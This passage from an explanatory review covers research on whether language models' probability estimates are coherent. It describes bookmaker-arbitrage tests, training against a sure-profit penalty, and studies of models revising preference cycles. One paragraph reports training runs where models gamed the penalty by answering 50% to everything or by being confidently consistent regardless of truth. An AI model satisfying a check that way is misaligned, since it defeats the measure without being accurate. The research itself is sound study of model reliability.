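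He then compared the two formats and found much larger conflicts. Having a model price the same claim in both formats would let a trader take an average of $15.10 per $100 of tickets from the smallest model and $6.40 from the largest. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities but very inconsistent about which of two mountains was higher or which of two rivers was longer. Dragonevskiy suggests that its answers varied with the wording where it didn't know the facts. He looked for these patterns after his planned test had failed, so they are weaker evidence than if he had predicted them.

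He also offers an explanation. Suppose half the writers in a model's training data assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it wrote 60% of the text in one style and 40% of the text in another. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% in the first style and 40% in the second. A trader can buy a $1 ticket on the claim from the model for $0.40 in the second style, sell it back for $0.60 in the first, and keep $0.20 whether or not the claim is true. More data wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the text correctly. Unlike Goldstein's argument, this one doesn't depend on how a program picks words from the model's probabilities, but it applies only when training rewards nothing but imitation.

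Dragonevskiy's remedy is to train the model with a penalty based on a bookmaker's sure profit, like the one Andrews proposed. In his first attempt, this nearly eliminated conflicts between a claim and its negation, but two of the four training runs went wrong. Some models learned to answer 50% to everything, and others became confident and consistent without regard to the truth, both of which leave a bookmaker with no sure profit.

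In a second experiment, he added a penalty for wrong answers about known facts. The table shows average results from ten training runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Profits are per $100 of tickets.

| | Before training | Trained on facts only | Also trained against the bookmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from a claim and its negation (median) | $23.70 | $28.20 | $0.15 |
| Profit from one claim in two formats (mean) | $9.70 | $11.60 | $4.10 |
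| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

Training on facts alone made the model more accurate but no more coherent. Adding the bookmaker removed most of the conflict without reducing accuracy, and eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. The improvement carried over to claims that weren't in the training data. When he dropped the bookmaker and kept only the penalty for wrong answers, conflicts between a claim and its negation fell by more than half, but conflicts between formats didn't fall.

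The results for a 7-billion-parameter model were less reliable. Its conflicts between a claim and its negation disappeared and its conflicts between formats fell by about half, but in one of four runs its accuracy on facts dropped to near chance. Dragonevskiy also noticed that, even before this training, the model gave almost every claim a probability near 0 or 1. A model that gives a claim a probability near 1 and its negation a probability near 0 passes the test even if the claim is false. Some of the apparent coherence of larger models may therefore be overconfidence.

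Some evidence suggests that ordinary training for accuracy can also help. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for good forecasts and found that it also became harder to exploit, although they hadn't trained it for consistency. This differs from Dragonevskiy's result for training on facts alone, perhaps because forecasting rewards a model for getting its uncertainty right.

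The model does not have to recognise a conflict in any of these experiments. Training adjusts its answers, as the trading agent's updates adjusted its values. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and correct its answers afterwards. Dragonevskiy tried replacing a model's forecasts with the nearest coherent set. This guarantees coherence, but it had a mixed effect on accuracy, which rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on questions about a claim and its negation and fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on questions that worded the same claim in different ways.

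### Telling a model about the conflict

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would choose to remove cycles from their own preferences. They took random sets of six cards from Dominion, a deck-building card game, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card in each pair they would rather have. GPT-4's answers contained far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo's. The researchers then showed each model a cycle from its own answers and asked whether it wanted to remove the cycle. They worded the question six ways, three of which asked whether the model wanted to keep the cycle instead. GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

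GPT-4, a model from 2023, already treated a cycle as something to fix once someone had pointed it out. But Lucassen and colleagues didn't ask about the cards again, so we don't know whether its choices changed. Its answer also doesn't settle which of the preferences it would give up. And a decision in one conversation has no effect on the next unless someone adds it to the model's input or uses it in training.

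Pointing out a conflict may change a model's answer without making its answers more coherent overall. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, 2025) reports that models, even accurate and well-calibrated ones, are moderately inconsistent in how they respond when a user challenges their answers.

The best evidence that seeing a conflict helps comes from Andrews and Sarkar's grouped questions, although they never told the model that anything was wrong. Asking about an event together with its opposite, or about all 14 events at once, helped, but grouping less closely related pairs made things worse. A longer list of questions therefore isn't enough, and the group seems to have to include the particular questions whose answers constrain one another. The one form of general advice they tried, a forecasting procedure, made the model's answers much less coherent.

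Some forecasting systems already put conflicting answers side by side. Andrews describes one by Alur and colleagues (2025) in which a supervising model reconciles different forecasts of the same event. This should stop a trader from buying and selling the same ticket at two prices. It wouldn't necessarily stop him from exploiting conflicts between forecasts of different events, such as "a small fall" and "a small fall or a small rise".

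None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to show a model its own conflicting forecasts, let it revise them, and measure how much a bookmaker could still win. Researchers would need to repeat the measurement in new conversations, with both the old questions and new ones, because a model might repair every conflict it could see and be just as exploitable the next time someone asked it a single question in isolation.
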